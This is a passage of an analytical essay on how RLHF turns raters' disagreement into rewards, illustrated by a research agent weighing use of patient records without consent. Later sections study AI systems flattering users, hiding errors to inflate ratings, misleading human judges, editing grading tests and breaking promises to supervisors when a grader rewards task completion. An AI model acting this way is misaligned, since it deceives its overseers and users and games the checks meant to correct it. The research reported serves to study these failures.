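Another proposal, from Ai2, is a benchmark whose standards scientists help to set. One test could check whether an agent reviewing the literature overlooks contradictory evidence, and another whether a coding agent opens files without authorisation. Neither test exists yet, but the second would be useful for the dementia study, because a program could automatically check whether the agent opened patient records before anyone approved access.

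But such a test takes the permissions as given. If the hospital had authorised access without consulting patients, an agent that chose option A would pass. Scientists could write a harder test in which the hospital permits access but the consent form doesn't. They would then have to agree on the right answer, and patients should have a say in it, since they gave the consent.

### When most people are wrong

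Even if developers solved all these problems and recorded exactly what a well-informed, representative public wants, they would still have to decide whether AI systems should follow human preferences at all. Dale and Saad (2024) argue in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* that it is far from obvious that they should. Some people are sadists, and humanity's moral record suggests that a system faithful to our preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. Preferences are a popular target partly because researchers know how to measure them, but that doesn't show they are the right target.

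Dale and Saad examine evolution as a source of error in human values. If you learned that someone had slipped you a pill that made you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, the belief might still be true, but you would no longer have good grounds for it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values. Natural selection favoured values that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. Some debunking arguments target only particular values, such as the tendency to put our own species first. If the argument against that tendency is sound, nearly every rater undervalues laboratory animals, and even a perfectly representative sample of raters would reproduce the mistake.

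These arguments are very controversial, as Dale and Saad acknowledge. Critics reply, for instance, that the same reasoning would undermine many of our other beliefs. But the objection to following preferences doesn't depend on evolution. Kirk and colleagues point out that people can prefer things that are bad for them, or that come at someone else's expense. A large majority might be happy for researchers to use the records of a small group of patients without their consent, and it would be odd to treat that majority as proof that this is fair.

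The philosopher Iason Gabriel replies that developers need principles that people widely regard as fair, chosen by a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage. They don't need to discover the true moral theory. People who lose the argument may still accept the outcome if the process treated them fairly. Huang and colleagues take this view as a basis for their method. Research ethics already works somewhat like this. When two committees disagree, nobody can prove which is right, but a hospital that asked a committee can answer a patient's complaint better than one that decided for itself.

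Developers have good reason to settle contested questions through a fair procedure rather than privately, but this approach has two weaknesses. Choosing a procedure is itself a moral decision, because someone has to decide who takes part and what counts as an arbitrary advantage. And a procedure is only fair to those it includes. Dale and Saad suggest that the right alignment target may depend on what a system can affect. In their view, a personal assistant whose actions matter only to its owner might reasonably follow the owner's preferences, while a system acting for a larger body might follow the combined preferences of the people with a stake in it. A research agent using hospital records is closer to the second case, so a fair procedure would have to include patients as well as researchers.

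Developers can appoint people to represent animals, but those people need some view of how to weigh an animal's suffering against a possible treatment, and they can't get that view by surveying the animals.

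## What does a model learn when its raters disagree?

Developers have to turn raters' conflicting judgements into one reward model. In standard RLHF, the rule for doing this follows from the way developers fit the scores, and nobody chooses it. It amounts to a voting method called the Borda count, which can put a plan first even when most raters prefer another.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgement but is missing from the training data. Examples include the rater's values and how the rater understood the instructions, which was part of the problem with the three psychiatrists. The reward model receives only the plans and the choices, so if 55% of raters pick plan A over plan B, it can't distinguish firm disagreement between two groups from uncertainty shared by all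 the raters.

### How fitting scores becomes counting votes

A plan's Borda count is its average share of wins over the alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks plans by Borda count if raters compare every pair equally often, there is plenty of data, and the model can give each plan any score.

The proof is short. Let w_ij be the share of raters who prefer plan i to plan j, and let P_ij be the share that the fitted scores predict. The fit minimises the sum of −ln P over all the comparisons. Nudging plan i's score upwards changes the average loss on each pair that contains it at a rate of P_ij − w_ij. At the best fit these changes cancel out, so for every plan i:

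Σ_j P_ij = Σ_j w_ij

Each plan's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins, though the prediction for a single pair can be wrong.

If plan i has a higher fitted score than plan j, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that i is more likely than j to beat any third plan, and that i beats j more than half the time. Plan i therefore has more predicted wins, and since predicted and actual totals match, it also has more actual wins. Plans with equal scores have equal totals, so ranking plans by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

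*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the matching condition to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results, long before RLHF. Training directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that DPO, the best-known method of this kind, still has no theory of whose preferences count.

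### A plan that nobody ranks last

In the dementia study, plan A uses the de-identified records without asking for a waiver, plan B asks for a waiver first, and plan C drops the study. Suppose 55% of raters rank the plans A, B, C from best to worst, and 45% rank them B, C, A. All the raters prefer asking for a waiver to dropping the study, but the minority would rather drop it than use the records without asking.

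Plan A wins 55% of its comparisons with B and 55% with C, so its Borda count is 0.55. Plan B wins 45% against A and 100% against C, so its count is 0.725. Plan C's count is 0.225. B ranks first, although a majority prefers A to B. Solving the matching condition gives fitted scores of about 0.99 for A, 1.52 for B and 0 for C.

| Comparison | Actual share | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
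| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fit reproduces every plan's total, but its prediction for each comparison is off by about 18 percentage points. For example, its scores imply that 63% of raters prefer B to A, when 45% do. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because none of this error comes from noise.

B isn't obviously the wrong answer. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options over those with narrow majority support. Nobody ranks B last, while 45% rank A last, so many people would choose B, and a research ethics committee might too. The usual complaint about the Borda count is that it rewards blandness. I suspect most developers wouldn't strongly object to the rule if they saw it, but they should know they are using it.

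### Who chooses the comparisons

Plan C has little support, but including it changes which plan wins. If developers leave it out for that reason, only A and B are compared, and A wins with 55%, even though no rater has changed their mind.

The winner can change even if C stays in the pool. If developers draw both plans in each comparison at random from the same pool, A wins when versions of C make up less than a tenth of the pool, and B wins when they make up more. For example, A comes first in a pool of 20 plans with ten versions of A, nine of B and one of C, but B comes first if developers add two rewordings of C.

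In practice a language model usually writes the candidates, and Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that such models tend to produce many versions of a few answers. So the winner can depend on how often the model suggests dropping a study. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues, which gives less weight to plans that closely resemble many others. Someone still has to decide which plans count as similar. For example, "postpone the study until patients can be asked" could be a rewording of C or a fourth option, and people who care about consent will probably say it's a fourth option.

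Raters can also influence the outcome by misreporting their preferences. If the 55% who favour A falsely ranked B last, B would lose most of its wins over C, its Borda count would fall to 0.45, and A would win. This is unlikely to happen by accident, since more than 35% of all raters would have to do it. I wouldn't worry much about it with paid strangers, but I would worry more with a small panel of experts who know one another.

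Developers often ask several raters about each pair and keep only the majority's choice, which can change the rule the model learns. With enough raters per pair, the model follows the Copeland rule, which ranks plans by how many others they beat in a majority vote, and A comes first. With only three raters per pair, the majority prefers A to B just 57% of the time, and B still comes first. A overtakes B at about 19 raters per pair, far more than most datasets have.

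### What comparisons leave out

A comparison records which plan a rater prefers, but not how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which plan X is worth 0 to everyone. In one world, plan Y is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest, so its average value is 1. In another world, Y is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so its average is −1. Raters split evenly between X and Y in both worlds, so no method can determine from these comparisons, however many there are, whether Y has a higher average value than X.

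For patient records, the stakes could differ greatly from person to person. A researcher who has to wait three months for a waiver loses some time, while a patient whose diagnosis leaks may lose a job. The patient's vote would count no more than the researcher's, and patients may not be among the raters at all.

The fit does rank plans by average value when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every plan, which is why careless mistakes do fairly modest damage. The ranking can depart from average value when disagreement concentrates on particular plans, as it does on A.

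Asking each rater a second question can help show whether an even split between two plans reflects indifference or disagreement. If raters are indifferent, about half will give the same answer when asked again a week later, whereas nearly all will if they form two firm camps. Halpern and colleagues' survey describes results showing that, under certain assumptions, two linked comparisons per rater reveal the mix of views in the population, which unlinked comparisons cannot. To link comparisons, developers need only an anonymous number for each rater.

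### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each plan a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version, a plan has an average score μ and a spread σ, and the chance that a rater prefers plan a to plan b is

P = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ converts its input into a probability using the bell curve. For the patient-records ratings, an average of 3 and a spread of 20 for A, 0.5 and 0.3 for B, and −0.5 and 0.3 for C fit well. They predict that A beats B 55% of the time and C 57% of the time, and that B beats C 99% of the time.

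Developers then have to decide how to use the spread. Plan A has the higher average score, but a cautious developer could instead judge each plan by the score it has only a 1% chance of falling below, about 2.33 spreads under its average. That score is −44 for A and −0.2 for B, so this developer would choose B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on chatbot ratings that mixed two goals, helpfulness and harmlessness, without recording which goal applied. They then had reward models score 187 pairs of answers to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of pairs. The best cautious version did so in 13%, and judged helpfulness with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Without the caution, the same model scored the harmful answer higher in 32% of pairs, so the spread helped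 only when the team used it to make the scoring more cautious.

The test favoured the method, because the team had a language model relabel half the data to make the two goals conflict more. The reward models are also very old by now. I find the method more convincing as a way to detect disagreement among raters. The plans' recorded features explained 77% to 89% of the variation in scores when the ratings served one goal, but only 53% when the team mixed ratings for both goals. A developer could use a drop like that to find and read the plans that raters disagree about.

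The method needs no information about raters, but it also can't show who objects to a plan, which matters for an agent that makes many decisions in one run. Suppose each of two decisions gains one group a point and costs another group a point. If both go against the patients, they lose two points. If the decisions go against different groups, everyone breaks even. The spread of scores at each step is the same in both cases. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, make this objection and propose keeping a set of complete reward functions or policies, each with a consistent point of view. (Scoring whole runs rather than steps would also deal with it, at the price of vaguer feedback.)

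Their method starts with random candidates and puts the recorded preferences in a random order. It takes each preference in turn and discards the candidates that fail it, unless all the remaining ones fail. Contradictory preferences therefore favour different candidates in different shuffles. The survivors, with some random changes, form the next generation. The method needs no group labels. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested it on simulated grid worlds, robot tasks and jailbreaks, which are very different from research ethics.

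### One reward model for each point of view

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains a small group of weighted reward models to reproduce the split among raters. If 55% of raters prefer A to B, models with 55% of the total weight should score A above B. Two models would be enough in the patient-records case, one with the majority's ranking and a weight of 0.55, and the other with the minority's ranking and a weight of 0.45.

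The team trains the models one at a time, focusing each new model on the comparisons where the existing ones get the vote shares most wrong, and then readjusts all the weights. On four datasets, two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single reward model with fixed preferences could. The gains levelled off at around six models.

This method requires several raters per pair, but not their identities. That makes it fairly practical, although one of its four datasets contains scores from models instead of human raters. Many different mixes of opinion can produce the same vote shares, so the reward models need not correspond to real groups of people, and I would be wary of calling one of them "the patients' view".

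Personalised methods go further and learn what each individual wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on pairs of answers to personal questions about art, lifestyle and society. In each pair, one answer met the particular user's needs and the other was designed not to. The best model chose correctly in at most 76% of cases in any subject, and models fine-tuned for personalisation did so in 49% to 68%.

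Nobody should have expected much personalisation in the main test, because the models received no information about the user. Their above-chance scores probably came from differences in general quality, since human checkers also rated the rejected answers somewhat lower for accuracy and helpfulness. Variations on the test were more informative. Adding a user's past questions made general-purpose reward models less accurate. When another model first turned those questions into a list of what the user probably wanted, accuracy returned to its earlier level and often exceeded it. When Ma and colleagues supplied the user's true criteria, accuracy was nearly perfect. So finding out what a user wants is much harder for the models than applying it.

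Learning each rater's judgments takes a lot of data. In PluriHarms, 100 ratings per person still left large errors. Many methods reduce the data needed by assuming that people share a few underlying concerns and differ only in how much weight they give them. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) examines when this works and finds that a varied set of users is essential. If nobody in the data cares about re-identification, the model cannot learn that concern from it.

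### Protecting the group that does worst

Another approach is to choose the plan that leaves the least satisfied group as well off as possible. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, models the raters as a mixture of groups and trains for the worst-off one. If each group in the example gives its first choice 1 point, its second 0.5 and its last 0, B wins because it gets at least 0.5 from every group, while A and C each get 0 from one group. B would still win if the minority were 5% of raters instead of 45%, whereas the Borda count would then favour A.

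This method looks attractive for research ethics, where the people at risk may be a small group. But it requires group membership to be known or inferred from the ratings, and it requires scores that mean the same thing in every group. Comparisons don't provide such scores. A Bradley–Terry fit spreads a group's scores further apart the more consistently its members answer, regardless of what is at stake for them. The method can also give a veto to a tiny group with unreasonable demands, so someone has to decide which groups count.

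*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also applies the worst-case idea to evaluation, comparing models to find a choice that holds up in every group of raters. This is useful for deciding which model to deploy, but it doesn't show that training for the worst-off group works.

### Choosing a voting rule on purpose

Developers could instead decide which properties they want in a rule for combining ratings, and pick one that has them. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Copeland rule requires only the share of raters who prefer one plan to the other in each pair, so ordinary comparisons are enough. A rule that counts first choices would require fuller rankings.

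If every rater prefers B to C, the reward model should score B higher. The Borda count guarantees this basic property, called unanimity, but a real reward model may not. It scores all plans with one set of parameters, so a change that improves the fit on one pair can worsen it on another. Halpern and colleagues' survey describes a proof by Ge and colleagues that this tradeoff can reverse even a unanimous preference when the score is a weighted sum of a plan's features.

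Researchers have since found fixes. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy reweighted the Bradley–Terry loss so that the scores respect unanimous preferences. Their method also makes the scores match the majority preference on every pair when those preferences form a consistent order. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proves similar guarantees for a different procedure, which may discard some majority preferences but never a unanimous one.

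In the patient-records case, following the majority in every pair means ranking the plans A, B, C. An agent trained this way would open the records without asking, based on a 55% vote. These guarantees sound desirable, but whether that outcome is better than the Borda count's compromise is a moral question that a proof can't settle.

Majority preferences can form a cycle. If a third of raters rank the plans A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A maximal lottery handles such cycles by choosing a plan at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative beats the lottery on average. Here each plan has a one-third chance. When one plan beats all the others, as A does in the original example, the lottery always picks it. A method called Nash learning from human feedback trains a model towards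 the maximal lottery by having it compete against versions of itself.

Maximal lotteries have a good theoretical guarantee on the ratio of the highest possible average benefit to the average benefit a method achieves, where a lower ratio is better. The guarantee depends on η, which measures how closely raters' choices follow what is at stake for them. According to the survey, Gölz and colleagues proved that for large η this ratio can reach at least about η for the standard fit, but never exceeds about η/2 for a maximal lottery. No method has a better guarantee when each rater makes a single comparison. The guarantee is about the worst case, so another method can still do better in a particular case. For example, if the 45% who rank A last would suffer badly from it, the lottery still picks A, and the Borda count does better.

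| Method | What developers need from raters | Choice in the patient-records case |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry fit | Single comparisons | B |
| Range of scores, judged cautiously | Single comparisons | B |
| Several weighted reward models | Several raters per pair | A or B, if a model is drawn by weight |
| Personalised reward model | Many ratings from each person | Depends on the user |
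| Worst-off group | Group membership, or a guess at it, and comparable scores | B |
| Copeland rule or maximal lottery | Reliable vote shares for each pair | A |

### The alignment trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that RLHF faces a deeper obstacle than the choice of rule, because no version of it can be representative, tractable and robust all at once. They call this the alignment trilemma. RLHF is representative if its estimate of the value of a model's behaviour is within ε of the true average across the population. It is tractable if the data and computing it requires don't grow explosively. It is robust if the behaviour stays acceptable with probability at least 1 − δ under disruptions such as attacks or changed conditions.

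They claim that for a global population, with ε below 0.01 and δ below 0.001, the work grows at least as fast as 2^d, where d is the number of dimensions of context that matter. With 50 dimensions, that is about 10^15. They also say that representing a global population takes 10 million to 100 million samples, while developers collect 1,000 to 10,000 from similar people.

The paper states the trilemma informally, without proof, and its definitions don't seem to require such large samples. If people score a model's behaviour from 0 to 1, about 9,600 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion. At $1.55 for a three-minute judgement, that costs about $15,000 per question. Ten million samples would make sense for estimating the average this precisely in each of 1,000 separate groups, but the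 definition is much less strict. A model could count as representative even if it treated a tenth of the population terribly, as long as the estimated average was right.

The robustness requirement has a similar problem. It is defined for disturbances drawn at random, so 3,000 random tests without a failure would be good evidence that δ is below 0.001. The argument that the problem is intractable assumes that developers must search for the worst possible disturbance. That search can be very hard, and real attackers don't choose at random, but the requirement as defined doesn't include it.

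The exponential also depends on treating every combination of circumstances as unrelated to the others, but a model that learns something about consent from heart records can apply it to dementia records. If each of 50 features independently added to or subtracted from a plan's acceptability, the model would have about 50 quantities to learn. Real ethical judgements involve more than that because features interact, as when a waiver is fine for old records but wrong for genetic ones, but they still involve fewer than 10^15 separate facts.

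Sahoo and colleagues concede that worst-case reasoning may overstate the difficulty and that they haven't tested where real systems stand. They also say that current systems can improve a great deal before they reach any theoretical limit. I agree, and this is the main reason to think the trilemma doesn't constrain them yet. Developers today face more ordinary limits, because they recruit too narrowly and experts are expensive. The paper's trade-offs still exist in a weaker form. For example, opening a rating scheme to the whole world lets in people who want to sabotage it.

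### Acting once

None of this removes the disagreement. A chatbot can often respond by setting out the case for each option and leaving the user to decide, for example when asked whether a hospital may reuse old records. Halpern and colleagues (2025) describe three ways to use a set of models with different values: show several answers side by side, let the user choose a point of view, or pick a model at random each time so that a variety of views appears over many conversations.

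A research agent at the hospital either opens the records today or leaves them closed. If one group of raters accepts only opening them and another accepts only leaving them closed, no training method can satisfy both. Sometimes a compromise such as B exists, but B only passes the question to a committee, which must then allow or refuse the study.

Choosing at random works well for a chatbot but is a poor solution here. Suppose the agent opens the records with probability 0.55, to match the raters. After five independent runs on the same hospital's data, the chance that the records are still closed is 0.45⁵, or about 2%. Nobody can undo a disclosure, so repeated random choices almost always end with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues suggest that a model can sometimes decline to answer on highly contested issues, but an agent that declines to do the study has chosen plan C, which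 55% of raters rank last.

Some decisions can be left to each person they affect. The hospital could write to its former patients and let the agent use only the records of those who agree. This would respect more people's wishes than any vote, but it takes time, and the patients who reply may differ from those who don't in ways that distort the results. The hospital would still have to decide whether to use the records of patients who have died or moved away.

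## What happens when a model is trained hard on flawed feedback?

Most of a research agent's decisions never reach a patient or a committee, so its behaviour in those cases depends on its training. Whatever rule developers use to turn ratings into scores, they then train the model to score highly. This training can turn a slight preference among raters into something the model does almost every time.

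### How 60% of raters becomes 94% of reports

Suppose an agent can write either a candid report that the user's favourite hypothesis failed or a flattering report that emphasizes the only result supporting it. Before RLHF, the agent writes the flattering report 20% of the time. Raters prefer the flattering report in 60% of comparisons, so under the Bradley–Terry model it scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the candid one.

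RLHF looks for the model with the highest value of

average reward − β × drift

Drift is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the reports that the new model writes, also known as the KL divergence. The number β sets the price of drifting, so a smaller β means harder training. At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one report to the other brings no gain, which means that reward − β ln(new/old) must be equal for both. Rearranging gives

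new probability = old probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, training multiplies the odds of a flattering report, initially 1 to 4, by 1.5^(1/β).

| β | Odds multiplied by | Flattering reports after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 94% |

With the drift penalty set at β = 0.1, the model flatters 94% of the time, although 40% of raters wanted candour. The reward model matches the raters' preferences exactly, so the distortion comes from training the model to favour the higher-scoring report, with only the drift penalty to limit how far it shifts.

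RLHF works well for the same reason. If raters favour asking for a waiver by 73 to 27, a model that initially proposes it 5% of the time will propose it more than 99% of the time after training at β = 0.1. That remains true if raters accidentally choose the wrong plan in one answer out of ten. Hard training makes up for random mistakes but magnifies mistakes that raters share. On a contested question, it can also reduce a minority view to far less than its share among raters. If raters split 55 to 45 and the model initially chooses each plan equally often, training at the same β leads it to choose the majority's plan 88% of the time.

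### When training increases sycophancy

Flattering reports are an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter people even when this makes its answers less accurate. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that, at the optimum above, RLHF increases sycophancy exactly when agreeing with the user's false belief has a positive covariance with e^(reward/β) among the starting model's answers. This means agreement has to be over-represented among the answers that training favours most.

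Under light training, whether a model becomes more agreeable depends on whether agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under hard training, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every candid report scores 1, while 90% of flattering reports score 0 and 10% score 3. Candid reports have the higher average, and light training (β = 2) reduces flattery from 20% to 17%. But hard training (β = 0.5) raises it to 58%, because the model learns to write the kind of flattering report that scores 3. A developer who checked only average scores, or only a lightly trained model, would expect hard training to reduce flattery.

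Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models favour agreement. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of prompts. The team then generated several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the results more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. Although the reward models favoured correction more often than not, harder training would therefore still make a model worse on a large minority of questions.

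Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep sycophancy at its starting level:

λ = max(0, β ln(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of e^(reward/β) over agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over correcting answers. In the example with two reports, λ is 0.41, the whole gap between their scores, so the correction returns the model to its original 20% rate of flattery but doesn't lower that rate. Shapira and colleagues prove that no other policy meeting this limit stays closer to the ordinary RLHF result.

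The theory assumes unlimited comparisons and training that reaches the exact optimum, and the team hasn't tested the correction by training a model with it. The correction also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model trained against a detector may learn to exploit its errors. Developers must know which users are wrong, which may be feasible when the data refute a hypothesis. But if a user thinks the hospital may reuse its records without asking, a developer who penalises agreement is taking a side on an ethical question.

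Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. Scientists who rate an agent's work on their own projects are in this position. Bao and colleagues found that scientists favour hypotheses resembling their own, which makes the conjecture plausible, but nobody has tested it on research agents.

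### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

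OpenAI's checks before release had mostly looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it shared much of the new reward's bias and was poorly suited to detecting that bias. None of the release checks tested for sycophancy.

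The episode shows that this can happen in a very widely used product, but it isn't a clean test of the theory. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The ratings also came from users, who may enjoy flattery more than paid raters do.

### Training past what the ratings support

Having too few ratings can also cause trouble, even when the ratings have no shared bias. A reward model fitted to limited data makes errors, and hard training pushes the model towards outputs that the reward model overrates, a problem researchers call over-optimisation.

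Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a large reward model standing in for the human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised against the smaller ones. The large model's score, which counted as the truth, first rose and then fell. When they generated many answers and kept the best-scoring one, the true improvement followed

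improvement = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the drift, and a and b depend on the reward model. The improvement peaks at d = a/2b, and beyond a/b the result is worse than no training at all. In their experiments, the drift penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. Those models are very old, and newer ones may need less data.

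Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much training a given number of comparisons can support. They proved that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted drift. Once K passes about ln M, further drift brings no benefit and may do harm. The formula fitted experiments with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons well. More data helps slowly. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √(ln M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

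This could be especially problematic for ethical questions. The natural logarithm of 300,000 is about 12.6, while that of 20, the number of ethical labels from a thousand expert reviews, is about 3. Developers usually train on all their rewards together, so an amount of drift that suits plentiful coding feedback may be far too much for the few ratings on consent. Aouad and colleagues didn't test such mixtures, and what a model learns from other ratings may help it with ethical questions.

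In both studies a model supplied the true scores, so the errors came from limited data and imperfect reward models rather than from biased raters. When raters favour flattery, limiting drift doesn't reliably stop a model from learning to flatter. Going from 20% flattering reports to 100% requires a drift of only ln(1/0.2), or about 1.6, while drift in Aouad and colleagues' experiments reached about 8.

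### Raters who see part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) examines what RLHF teaches a model when raters see only part of a run. In this setup, the rater infers what happened from the visible part and scores the run accordingly. Training then favours runs that the rater believes went well.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose not attempting the installation is worth 0, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6 because it is harder to fix. A rater who sees no message might put the chance of a hidden failure at 10% and otherwise assume that the agent didn't try. The rater then values the run at −0.6, so hiding the error raises the score from −5 to −0.6 even though it makes the outcome worse. A more suspicious rater, who puts the chance at 90%, values the same run at −5.4, so hiding the error lowers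 the score.

Training a model hard on flawed feedback can lead to what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, where raters overestimate the model's work more than they would the best model's work. It can also lead to overjustification, where the model sacrifices real value to stop raters underestimating its work. The researchers compare overjustification to a PhD student who meets a supervisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next, but instead spends all of it proving how much work they did.

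They prove that if RLHF settles on a model that isn't truly the best, and the best model doesn't look best to the raters, at least one of these faults must appear. Their proof assumes that the same events always produce the same view for the rater. It starts from the identity

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

The model that RLHF selects has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the best model. Human evaluators must therefore overestimate its value more than the best model's, underestimate it less, or both. The proof doesn't assume that the model intends to deceive anyone.

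Developers could try to account for what raters believe. In small simulations with artificial raters, Lang and colleagues gave the learning system a correct description of those beliefs. The system found the best behaviour in three cases out of four, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings didn't contain enough information to identify the best behaviour. If a successful installation looks the same to the rater with and without hidden errors, no number of ratings can show how much the rater would mind the hiding.

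*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this idea by treating a rating as a judgment of what the rater thought had happened. Suppose a rater approves a dementia report because it seems to describe a study with a waiver, but the agent never asked for one. A reward model that is given the full run could learn that skipping the waiver is fine. If it is given only the report, as the rater was, it could learn that the rater values waivers, and might later apply this to full runs. Applying it to full runs depends on the reward model generalising as hoped, and the work is theoretical. Developers would also need to know what each rater believes, and showing raters more of the run may be easier.

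Evidence from real raters is weaker than it first appeared. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program. RLHF made people approve more answers without making the answers much more accurate. In one test with stories, people accepted 65% of wrong answers after RLHF, up from 41% before.

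Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll then examined the code and reported what they found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). In training, the model saw so little of each story that at least 86% of the questions were impossible to answer from it, and the reward model saw none of the story. When the three researchers used a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full text, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the original cuts to the text, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with people.

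In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team defends withholding the story from the reward model on the grounds that real raters often can't check long documents. That is reasonable, but it doesn't justify cutting the story for the model that had to answer. A research agent can usually read all the material, while its rater can't. The critics restored the text to both models at once, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when only the answering model has it.

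### Learning what the grader wants

All these problems start with faulty or incomplete ratings, but a model might also learn to aim for whatever its grader rewards even if the grader has been right every time. During training, such a model behaves just like one that tries to do what its developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to tell the two apart.

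Two copies of the same model were further trained on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then either keep its word or break it to finish a coding task.

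The team tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on what it had learned about the grader than the early version's did. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

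Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law as training went on, on average across 14 sets of tasks. When the documents instead set two of those other three against each other, the results changed much less over training. This makes it unlikely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

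Two further models had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests that graded them. On one style choice, the first shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The second shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 without the training.

The o3 evidence comes from one training run of a model that is now old, and most of the tasks were short and simple. The extra training on documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Still, the finding is worrying for ethics tests. An agent might ask for a waiver whenever it detects that someone is grading its treatment of patients, but use the records without asking when it expects a grade only for the research result. Accurate ratings wouldn't expose this if every rated case looked like an ethics test.

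### Rewards that a program can check

Research agents also train on rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. These can limit sycophancy, because praising a user's broken code doesn't make it pass the tests. Shapira and colleagues argue that if a checked reward still favours the wrong answer, the check is badly specified.

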